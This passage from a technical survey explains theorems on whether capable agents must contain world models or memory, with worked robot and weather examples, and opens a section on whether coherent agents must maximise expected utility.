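- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
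- The second batch can present it with many different decision problems. For any two different sets of probabilities that the first batch could imply, at least one of these problems has a different best choice.

Suppose a forecaster studies the morning's weather data and leaves a note for a colleague, who can later buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If the ticket always costs 50p, the note only needs to record whether rain is more likely than not. But if the price could be anything up to £1, the note needs to give the probability itself. At 62p, for example, the colleague should buy the ticket if the probability is 0.65 but not if it is 0.60, and any two different probabilities lead to different decisions at some price between them. The shortest note that always leads to the best decision therefore contains the exact probability in some form. If the price were always a multiple of 10p,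 it would be enough to know which two prices the probability lies between.

The note is an identifiable part of the system and the colleague uses it, so this result comes much closer to the mechanical sense of "contains" than the original theorem does. However, the result applies only to regulators that make perfect decisions with the smallest possible memory.

Control theory has a similar result called the *internal model principle*. Under certain assumptions, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain something that can generate them. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) gives integral control as the historical success story. A cruise control, for instance, can add up its speed errors over time and use the total to set the throttle. On a steady slope, the total stops changing once the error reaches zero, and it then supplies the extra throttle the slope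 requires. The total can settle at any constant value, so it serves as a model of constant disturbances. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind a more general version. The controller must always reach its target eventually and stay there, and from then on it must run without reacting to the process it controls. They consider the second requirement a strong assumption, since noise would force many real controllers to keep reacting. Proving that the controller models its environment in particular also requires assuming that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify in practice.

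### Coping with changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt replaced the weak notion of a model with a *causal model*, which specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly. It can therefore be used to predict the effects of an intervention. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To make good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

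The theorem covers any agent that knows which change has occurred and loses less than δ in expected utility after every change in a large family. (Here δ is an absolute difference in expected utility, not a fraction of the best achievable success.) Such an agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model becomes exact as δ falls to zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. As δ rises, the weakest causal links may become undetectable.

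The proof rests on several assumptions.

- The changes include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent cannot observe, and random mixtures of these interventions.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment on the way to affecting the utility. This fits diagnosis and prediction, but not steering a robot.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like, which rules out cases such as the storeroom where shutting the window always works.
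- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

The proof assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred, but its conclusion also applies to agents that are not told. An agent that can cope without being told could also cope after being told, by ignoring the information. Anything necessary for the easier task is therefore necessary for the harder one.

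The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose treating an infected patient is worth 1 point more than not treating them, treating a healthy one is worth 1 point less, and the doctor cannot examine anybody. If a share p of the patients is infected, treating them all gains 2p − 1 points per patient. This is negative when p is below one half, so she treats nobody. Now suppose she learns that a contaminated drip has infected a random share q of the ward, while the rest are as before. The gain becomes

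q + (1 − q)(2p − 1)

and we can raise q in successive questions until she decides to treat. If she switches at q = 0.375, then 2p − 1 = −0.6, so p = 0.2. Her decisions have revealed the infection rate on the original ward. We could then repeat the questions for a ward where a drug has given every patient a fever. If p is still 0.2, her policy reflects the fact that fever does not cause the infection.

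Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret for any of these changes.

They expected the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequences of decisions. The premise is a larger difficulty, because few agents have to cope with every possible intervention on every variable, including hidden ones. The theorem therefore does not show what an agent must know if it works in one stable environment.

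### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues answered that question by keeping the environment fixed and varying the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent can see which state it is in, and its policy is deterministic.

They build goals out of *sub-goals*. A sub-goal is a set of acceptable states or actions with a time limit (now, the next step, or eventually). Sub-goals can form a sequence, whose *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when the maintenance robot can either repair the machine or find an engineer. An either-or goal is as deep as its deepest alternative.

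The theorem states that if an agent's regret is at most δ for every goal up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, within a stated margin of error. These estimates form a world model that could simulate the environment one step at a time. Unlike the theorems that fit beliefs and a utility function to whatever an agent does, this one recovers the true probabilities to within that margin.

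### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose pressing a machine's reset switch starts it with probability 0.7, and we want to recover that figure from the robot's behaviour alone. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then press the switch ten times and start the machine *at most* k times; or
- turn right first, then press the switch ten times and start the machine *more than* k times.

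Before each press, the robot has to return to the machine and find it stopped, which it can always do eventually because every state is reachable from every other. The ten presses are therefore independent trials, and the chance of satisfying each alternative follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated trials.

The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative before it sees any results. When k = 6, the chance of at most six starts is 0.35 and the chance of more than six is 0.65, so an optimal robot turns right. When k = 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it turns left. We ask about every value of k and find that the robot switches from right to left at 7. The procedure subtracts one half from this switching point and divides by the number of trials to get an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. More trials would make the estimate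 finer.

An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. It can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 7, because 0.35 is far below 0.9 × 0.65. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. So poor performance makes the estimate less precise, but the robot's choices still contain information about the switch.

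Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The procedure uses only the robot's policy and works for any agent and environment that satisfy the assumptions.

### How accurate the model has to be

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The depth n is one more than twice the number of trials. Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the right state and taking the action and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more.

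| True probability P | Regret δ | Depth n | Trials | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 25 | 0.316 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. Richens and colleagues show that when regret is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster than in this formula, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

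In the last row of the table, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent's model may leave out the event altogether. Suppose the reset switch has a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire. The chance of no fire in 25 presses is 78 per cent, so a robot that treats fires as impossible will choose the "no fires" alternative, as will a robot with a perfect model. An optimal robot would have to choose differently only from 69 presses onwards (a depth of 139), when at least one fire becomes more likely than not. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with some regret, or with limited depth, need not learn every rare transition. This matters for an overseer who plans to extract the model and check the agent's plans against it, because the overseer may be looking for rare accidents.

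Richens and colleagues also point out that if n is large enough, the model must be accurate even when regret is close to 1. The mathematics is correct, but real agents may never satisfy the premise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic policies that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any regret bound below 1, it will exceed that bound on some sufficiently deep goal.

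For example, suppose an agent loses 1 per cent of its achievable success at every sub-goal. Its regret at depth n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.40 at a depth of 51 and 0.87 at a depth of 201. For P = 0.5, the formula's upper bound on the error is about 0.13 at the first depth and 0.14 at the second. The bound is lowest, about 0.12, at a depth of around 100. Beyond that, the growing regret outweighs the benefit of deeper goals.

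Lu and colleagues therefore require good performance only on goals that test a particular transition, and prove that the agent's model must be accurate for that transition. Their bound is also tighter than the earlier one when regret is small and the depth is moderate. At a depth of 100 in one experiment, it limited the error to 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent. However, to certify that the agent has learned the transition's true probability, an evaluator must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it.

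They tried this in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reached both by near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. An agent like this models some parts of its world accurately and others poorly, and it can do well on any task that stays within the accurate parts.

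### Why the range of goals matters

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove this for an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve on the next step. Suppose the robot can press either of two switches and has one chance to start the machine. If it presses the green one, we learn that green is at least as likely to work as red. The chances could be 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.02 and 0.01, or equal at any value from 0 to 1. So the robot needs to know which action is best for each goal, but we can't infer the probability of any single outcome from its choices.

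Deeper goals avoid this problem because they let us compare an event with repetitions of itself. We know how the chance of at most six starts in ten depends on the probability of a single start, even if we don't know that probability. Each value of k sets a threshold, and the robot's choice shows whether the true probability is above or below it. The ticket prices played the same role in Wentworth's theorem, where the colleague needs only a yes or no if there is one price but needs the exact probability to handle every price.

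Harwood and colleagues calculated that an optimal policy for one fixed goal contains only a small part of the information in its environment. A policy for many goals contains much more, because it also includes an answer to every either-or question we might ask. With 25 trials, finding the switching point for one transition takes up to five such questions if each answer halves the remaining range. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so covering all of them takes up to 10,000 questions.

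For each transition, the proof uses only the either-or goals with different values of k, not every goal up to depth n, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work. This makes the premise easier to satisfy than it first appears. But Harwood and colleagues complain that these goals feel unnatural, and it is hard to think of a job in which a robot must start a machine at most six times out of ten. With an ordinary goal, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer, the robot's choice still shows roughly which plan is more likely to succeed. However, a few hundred such comparisons might leave most of the individual probabilities undetermined.

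The goals also require the robot to commit to an alternative before it has any evidence. A robot that could press the switch a few times before choosing might do well even if it knew nothing about the switch at the start. The theorem therefore concerns agents that are already competent when the task begins. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent will have to learn partly during the task.

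Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose a robot operates a machine with two gauges that always move together because one drives the other. To pursue any goal in the normal environment, the robot needs only the probability of each pair of readings after each action. But if somebody jams one gauge, the robot also has to know which one drives which, so that it can predict whether the other gauge will still move.

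### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to these estimates and used only the goals given to the agent and the choices it made.

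They used a simpler kind of question than the one in the proof. For the reset switch, the robot would choose between ten starts in a row and k failures in a row. The chance of ten starts is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, while the chances of one, two and three failures are 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. An optimal robot therefore switches to ten starts at k = 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.72. This version has weaker guarantees but is much easier to run.

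| Steps of training | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 50 | Mean error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every depth, while deeper questions helped mainly up to a depth of about 50. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience of the environment. There are 100 pairs of states and actions, so 500 steps provide about five tries of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 would be off by about 0.13 on average after five tries, and by about 0.03 after 100. These figures are close to the errors at the greatest depth.

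None of the agents satisfied the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and amount of training, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem, as long as average regret was low. This suggests the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary, and later theorems cover average regret.

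Richens and colleagues built these agents with models inside them, so the experiment shows that the extraction procedure works when a model is present, but it cannot show that capable agents need one. A test of necessity would have to start with agents trained without an explicit model, select those with low regret on deep goals, and check whether the same procedure recovers the true probabilities.

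### The sense in which these agents contain a model

The theorem proves that the agent contains a world model in the informational sense, and Richens and colleagues claim no more than that. The robot's choices about left and right turns are enough to work out the probability that the switch works, but its program may not store that number anywhere.

The version quoted so far has "contain" in its title, but the conference proceedings list the same work as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Need" is right if it means that no agent can reach the required performance without a policy that encodes this information, but wrong if it means that every such agent must consult a model to decide what to do.

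This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Many researchers train agents without giving them an explicit model, partly because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Researchers can still build an agent without a separate model, but the theorem shows that if the agent becomes good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, its training must have captured the same information anyway. Leaving out the model therefore does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

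The procedure can also miss things an agent knows. An agent with an excellent model and a poor planner would make bad choices, which might reveal little about the model. Researchers might find more by examining its internal activity. So a failure to recover a model from behaviour does not show that the agent lacks one.

The proof also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment and act without randomness, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both conditions. Richens and colleagues did not settle what an agent would have to learn about facts it cannot observe, such as which floor of the building it is on or whether the engineer has gone home.

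## Memory, partial knowledge and what the world-model theorems leave open

The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover most real agents, because it assumes that the agent never acts at random, sees the full state of its environment, and keeps its regret low on every goal in the family. Several papers from 2026 drop these assumptions. Some version of the conclusion still holds in each case, but it is usually weaker and can fail at a much lower level of regret.

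### Agents that act at random

In the earlier question about the reset switch, the robot succeeds if it turns left and the machine starts at most k times in ten presses, or if it turns right and the machine starts more than k times. A robot that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever the value of k. No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so this robot meets a regret bound of 0.5 on every question of this kind, but we can learn nothing about the switch from its choices.

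Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that any regret bound below 0.5 is enough to recover the probabilities. If one alternative is clearly more likely to succeed, a robot with low regret has to choose it more than half the time. With δ = 0.2, for example, this applies whenever the better alternative has a chance above 62.5 per cent. An observer can therefore look for the value of k at which the robot's preference changes from right to left. With n trials, the error in the estimate is at most

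√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

L grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. The table compares this bound with the earlier one for deterministic agents, using P = 0.5 and 100 trials.

| Regret δ | Largest error, deterministic agent | Largest error, agent that may act at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
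| 0.6 | 0.079 | no guarantee |

Cifuentes also needs a smaller range of goals. "At most six starts in ten presses" covers 848 different sequences of starts and failures, and "more than six" covers the other 176. He shows that goals with just two fixed sequences, such as a run of starts or a run of failures, are enough. Richens and colleagues used goals like these in their experiment. For deterministic agents with regret below 0.5, Cifuentes gives a separate guarantee for these goals, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for the original bound.

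### Hidden states

The same result holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even for a robot whose broken camera makes every room look the same. Such a robot can pursue the test goals perfectly by making its opening turn and then wandering at random. Every state is reachable and there is no time limit, so it will eventually come across the switch and press it ten times. The opening turn is the only decision that matters, and to choose correctly the robot needs to know how reliable the switch is.

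Cifuentes points out that this depends on phrasing the goals in terms of the true state of the environment, so that the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with a broken camera could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for delay, which most real jobs have, might also make the result false, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy. The extension therefore concerns what an agent must know before it starts, and leaves open what it must work out along the way.

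### What an average can hide

Nayebi allows random policies too, and assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of bets. When the agent can see the full state, he uses the same either-or questions and bounds the average error over all transitions. The bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another proportional to the average regret.

Average error or regret over all transitions can be low even if the agent knows nothing about its world. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore be wrong by only 0.05 on average. Similarly, an agent that always bets on "at most k" and then acts at random loses only when a transition is common enough to exceed k, so its average regret on deep goals is about 0.05. An average regret of 0.05 therefore cannot show that an agent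 in this world has learned anything about it. With 1,000 states, the figure falls to 0.001.

This doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorem, which allows an average error of more than 0.05 at that level of regret. But it means an evaluator has to choose the bets carefully. The conditions Nayebi places on the bets in his results about hidden states would exclude the robot that always gives the same answer.

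Those results use a simpler kind of bet. The agent reports whether it expects some event to follow a fixed series of actions, and then the actions are carried out whatever it reported. The *margin* is the distance between the event's probability and one half. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret seldom bets the wrong way when the margin is large. If half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.4 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent gets at most 11 per cent of those large-margin bets wrong.

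### Why an agent has to remember

Suppose the robot is standing in a corridor that always looks the same. On some mornings it has just passed an engineer on her way to the workshop, and on others it has just seen her leave the building. It now has to bet on whether it will find her in the workshop. The chance that it will is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second.

If the robot stores the same thing in both cases, it has to bet "yes" with the same probability, b, in both.

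- After the first history, it wins with probability 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).
- After the second, it wins with probability 0.1b + 0.9(1 − b).
- These add up to 1, so its average chance of winning is 0.5 for every value of b.
- A robot that remembered what it saw would win with probability 0.9 in both cases.

The forgetful robot's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44, and no betting strategy can reduce it.

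Nayebi's general version has one history after which the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ and another after which it has a probability of at most ½ − γ. Betting the wrong way loses at least a share c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) of the achievable success. An agent whose memory merges the two histories bets the wrong way half the time on average, so its regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2. Now suppose an evaluator draws pairs of histories and bets at random, and a share q of the draws combine a merged pair with a bet of this kind. Then

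average regret ≥ q · c(γ)/2

With γ = 0.4, c(γ) is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.889. If q = 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.889/2, or about 0.089. So if a fifth of the draws call for opposite, confident bets, a system with an average regret below 0.089 cannot be merging all of those pairs, though it could still be merging some. At an average regret of 0.04, for example, merged pairs could account for up to 9 per cent of all draws.

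The theorem rules out a robot that reacts only to what it currently sees, but it allows many kinds of memory. The counting rule from the tiger problem satisfies it without storing a probability, and so does a lookup table. A language model that rereads its whole conversation has a complete record of it, so if we count the transcript as its memory, the theorem adds nothing. The theorem is informative only if we ask about a shorter summary that the model's choices depend on.

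### From bets to probabilities

A bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether its probability is above or below one half. Nayebi gives an example in which even perfect answers to every such bet leave the probability unknown. A screen is blank at first, then shows either 0 forever or 1 forever. Suppose the chance of 0 is 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. For a bet on any pattern of digits, the best answer is "yes" if the pattern allows a run of zeros and "no" if it doesn't. This rule is the same in both worlds, so we cannot tell from an optimal agent's answers which one it is in.

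Richens and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about repeated presses of a switch, but a hidden fact that is settled once cannot be repeated. Nayebi instead lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the engineer is in the workshop with probability 0.62, an optimal robot bets that she is there in the first six cases and takes the lottery in the other four. The estimated probability is the fraction of cases in which the robot bets on her being there, 6/10 = 0.6.

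With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). The table gives the square root of this bound for ten lotteries.

| Average regret | Bound on typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |

If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that treated every event as a coin toss would have a typical error of 0.29 but an average regret of only about 0.09. So the theorem can be used to recover probabilities from agents that see only part of their environment, but we can learn little from it about an agent unless that agent's regret is around 1 per cent or lower.

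Even a perfect agent cannot answer some questions. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of each action's outcomes are not generally enough to answer *counterfactual* questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a machine has a red switch and a green switch, and each starts it half the time. In one version, a hidden mechanism makes either both switches work or neither. In another, it makes exactly one work. The mechanism resets before each attempt, and a robot can press only one switch per attempt.

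Every experiment gives the same results with both machines. But if the robot presses red and nothing happens, green would certainly have failed on the first machine and worked on the second. An agent can choose perfectly without knowing which machine it has, so nobody can tell from its choices which one it is. This doesn't hold in an environment with no randomness, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what an untried action would have done.

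### Remembering which world one is in

An agent may also have to remember what kind of environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, by Yamin, Deka and colleagues, considers an agent that enters one of several environments without being told which. Two of these environments call for different actions at the same place. The paper's theorem assumes the following.

- In both environments, any policy close enough to optimal reaches that place within T steps with probability at least ρ.
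- No action is right in both environments, and the right actions are worth at least g more than the wrong ones.
- A reward counts for less the later it arrives, by a factor d for each step.
- The agent falls short of the best achievable value by at most ε, for every goal and in every environment.

If ε is below ½ρdᵀg, the agent's memory at that place must differ between the two environments. Suppose every good policy reaches the place after exactly 10 steps, d = 0.99 and g = 0.5, which makes the limit about 0.23. An agent with ε = 0.05 can choose wrongly at most 11 per cent of the time in each environment. Someone who could read its memory and initially thought the two environments equally likely could identify the right one at least 89 per cent of the time. If the decision comes after 200 steps, the limit falls to 0.03, because a mistake that far ahead has little effect on the total value.

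Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in half of the episodes its "up" and "down" controls are swapped. A memoryless network succeeded 19 per cent of the time, while one that could see its last three steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Two networks with a longer-term memory succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. A memoryless network that was told about the swap succeeded every time.

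Memory alone does not explain these gaps. Picking an arm at random would succeed half the time, so the memoryless network's 19 per cent success rate is partly due to a failure of training. A network that had long-term memory and was told about the swap succeeded only 78 per cent of the time.

The researchers also trained probes to read from each network whether the controls were swapped. When the networks first reached the fork, the probes did no better than chance. After the networks with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probes were 97 to 100 per cent accurate. The corridor gives no evidence about the controls, so no agent's memory can differ between the two versions of the maze when it first reaches the fork. No agent in this maze can therefore satisfy the theorem's performance condition. The theorem covers agents that already have the evidence when they reach the decision, while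 the agents in the experiment got it by trial and error.

A second theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for reconstructing the environment's local dynamics from the agent's memory. If the memory is good enough to predict the value of certain one-step test goals, someone can use it to predict what each action will do next. The error is at most twice the sum of the error in the predicted values and the error from test goals that do not fully cover the outcomes of interest. But good performance does not guarantee that the memory meets this condition. An agent in the maze, for example, needs to remember only whether its controls are swapped.

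### Knowing only part of the world

Real agents do not need to know what every action would do in every state. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about *affordances*, which are actions that achieve their intended result in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot arm is next to the block, but not when the arm is across the room.

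Their theorem covers deterministic agents that see the full state. Regret here is the absolute shortfall in the chance of success, and the agent may exceed a limit ζ on a share f of tasks. The agent's policy then determines the transition probabilities for the actions it can usefully take, and the theorem implies nothing about other actions. The typical scale of the error is

φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) )

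and the chance that the error exceeds φ by e or more is at most rⁿᵉ/(1 − r), where r = 2√(f(1 − f)). With 100 trials, ζ = 0.1 and f = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 3 per cent. If f rises to 0.2, the formula gives a number above 1 for the same error, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is a strong assumption, because one wrong belief can cause failures on many related tasks. Suppose a robot acts as though the reset switch works 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70 per cent. Asked about 100 presses, it will choose wrongly for nearly every value of k between 70 and 90. If it were equally wrong about a quarter of all transitions and right about the rest, it would fail on only about 5 per cent of the questions, but the failures would fall on consecutive values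 of k. The independence assumption excludes this robot, even though an overseer would want to detect an agent like it.

Khetarpal and colleagues also show why a partial model can be useful. If a task takes five steps and there are ten possible actions at each step, a planner has 100,000 sequences to consider, but only 243 if it narrows the choice to three actions per step. In their experiment with a simulated robot arm and three blocks, a language model predicted the results of actions. When the language model also selected which actions to consider, the planner found a rewarding arrangement after an average of 2.75 simulated searches. Without that selection, the planner found none in four searches. This is evidence that agents would do well with partial models, and a reason training might favour them, but an agent could still succeed in some other way.

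### How much one goal requires

At the other extreme, the optimal policy of an agent with only one goal carried exactly 20 bits of information about the environment in the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions. Harwood and colleagues proved this for deterministic policies without memory in a fully visible environment.

The proof depends on a symmetry. Two policies might differ only in one room, where the first presses the red switch and the second the green one. For any world where the first policy is best, there is an otherwise identical world where the switches' effects are swapped and the second policy is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of worlds, as long as the observer starts with no reason to favour one action's effects over another's. Harwood and colleagues also show that ties for first place almost never occur. The result holds whether the agent maximises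 total reward over a fixed period, a discounted total or a long-run average.

Writing the policy down also takes exactly twenty bits, two for each of the ten states, so every detail of an optimal policy reflects something about the world.

Harwood and colleagues ask whether, for near-optimal policies, the information could be bounded in terms of how far performance falls short of the optimum. Any useful bound must also depend on how much the agent's choices affect its reward. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.500 and every other state gives 0.501. The optimal policy still carries 20 bits, but even the worst policy has a regret of no more than 0.002, so a robot that always takes the first action on its list is near-optimal while carrying no information.

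### Modules, emotions and matching memories

Nayebi derives three further claims about what capable agents have in common. The first, *modularity*, is that if the bets fall into separate groups, such as questions about engineers and questions about machines, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions needed for each group. This follows from performance alone, but the guarantee is weak for groups that rarely come up. With γ = 0.4 and an average regret of 0.02, merged pairs with opposite answers can make up at most 9 per cent of draws within a group that accounts for half of the bets, but up to 90 per cent within a group that accounts for a twentieth.

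Nayebi calls this informational modularity, and it doesn't require separate modules in the ordinary sense. A robot could use a single number from 1 to 4 to record both whether the engineer is in and whether the machine is working, with no part of its memory devoted to either fact alone.

The claim about emotion starts with an agent whose circumstances can change and reverse the right answer to the same question. For example, a lift might come 90 per cent of the time on a normal day but only 10 per cent after a fire alarm. If the alarm has stopped and the corridor looks normal, a robot with low regret still has to remember that it rang. This need for memory follows from the robot's performance, by the same argument as before.

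Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which can persist and affect many kinds of behaviour at once. He presents this as a point about functional organisation and makes no claim about experience. But the comparison goes beyond the theorem, which requires only that the agent distinguish the two situations when the difference matters. The robot could do this by checking a log entry whenever it needs a lift, without a lasting variable that influences everything it does.

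The third claim, that two capable agents will have matching memories, requires more than good performance. Nayebi assumes that both agents' regret approaches zero on the same set of bets, and that whenever two histories differ in a way that matters, some bet calls for opposite answers. He also assumes *minimality*, meaning that each agent's memory merges any two histories that lead to the same confident bets. Under these assumptions, the state of either agent's memory determines the state of the other's.

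The conclusion that agents' memories must match depends heavily on minimality. A robot that also remembers the colour of the engineer's jacket can bet just as well as one that doesn't, but their memories differ. Minimality can even conflict with knowing probabilities. With γ = 0.4, a minimal agent has to merge histories that differ only in giving an event a probability of 0.91 or 0.99, while an agent that did well on the lottery questions would have to distinguish them.

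Two agents can match in the theorem's sense even if one stores the same facts as the other in a thoroughly scrambled code, so the theorem doesn't imply that two networks will show similar patterns of activity. Nayebi suggests that his result may help explain why researchers often find such similarities between artificial networks and brains, but that would need a further argument about why training favours similar codes.

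### From information to a part that is used

The memory theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent has something in the mechanical sense. When the corridor looks the same after two different histories, the robot can act differently only because of what it has stored. Swapping the two stored states would swap the robot's bets. So the robot must store and use something that distinguishes the histories. The theorem does not imply that the robot stores a probability or uses a model to predict the results of its actions.

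For world models the gap is wider. The earlier world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 trials for each transition, k can take 26 values, which gives 52,000 either-or questions. A developer could work out the best answers on another computer and store only those in the robot, where they would take up 6.5 kilobytes. An observer could then recover the transition probabilities from the robot's choices, although the robot would only be looking up answers.

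A limit on memory would change what the robot stores. The answers for each transition switch from one alternative to the other at a single value of k, so the developer could store just that value. Storing these values would take about 10,000 bits instead of 52,000. A list of them is close to a list of rounded probabilities, so compressing the answers produces something much more like a world model. This supports the suggestion that limits on memory are a main reason to expect structure inside capable systems.

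Even then, the robot does not have to use its list to plan. Suppose an engineer changes the stored value for the reset switch to show that it has become unreliable. The robot will change its answers to the either-or questions about that switch. If it plans with the list, it should also become more likely to look for an engineer when the machine stops, because attempting the repair is now less likely to work. If its decisions about repairs come from a separate set of stored answers, they will stay the same. The theorems allow both robots, so a developer can only find out which one they have built by making the change and seeing what the robot does.

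## Coherence theorems: must capable agents maximise expected utility?

The argument from coherence holds that capable agents will choose as though they were maximising expected utility, because any other way of choosing is wasteful. Researchers have used it since about 2007 to predict how advanced AI will behave, often as a step towards the claim that such AI will seek power. The argument needs a proof that an agent that avoids waste will choose this way, and the best-known theorems do not provide one.

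### Lotteries and the four axioms

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For the maintenance robot, attempting a repair might be a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a working machine and a 10 per cent chance of a ruined one. Reporting the fault is a lottery with one certain outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries are those of an expected-utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

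- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of X to a 50 per cent chance of Y, when the other 50 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
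- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

We can find the robot's utilities by giving a working machine a utility of 1 and a ruined one a utility of 0, then varying the chance of a successful repair until the robot is indifferent between attempting it and reporting the fault. If the robot is indifferent at 80 per cent, reporting has a utility of 0.8. A robot that satisfies the axioms will attempt any repair with a better chance than 80 per cent and report the other faults. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves the choices unchanged.

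If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then by the theorem the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. The theorem is not about how well the agent performs, so concluding that capable agents maximise expected utility also requires showing that capable agents satisfy the axioms.

### How a money pump works

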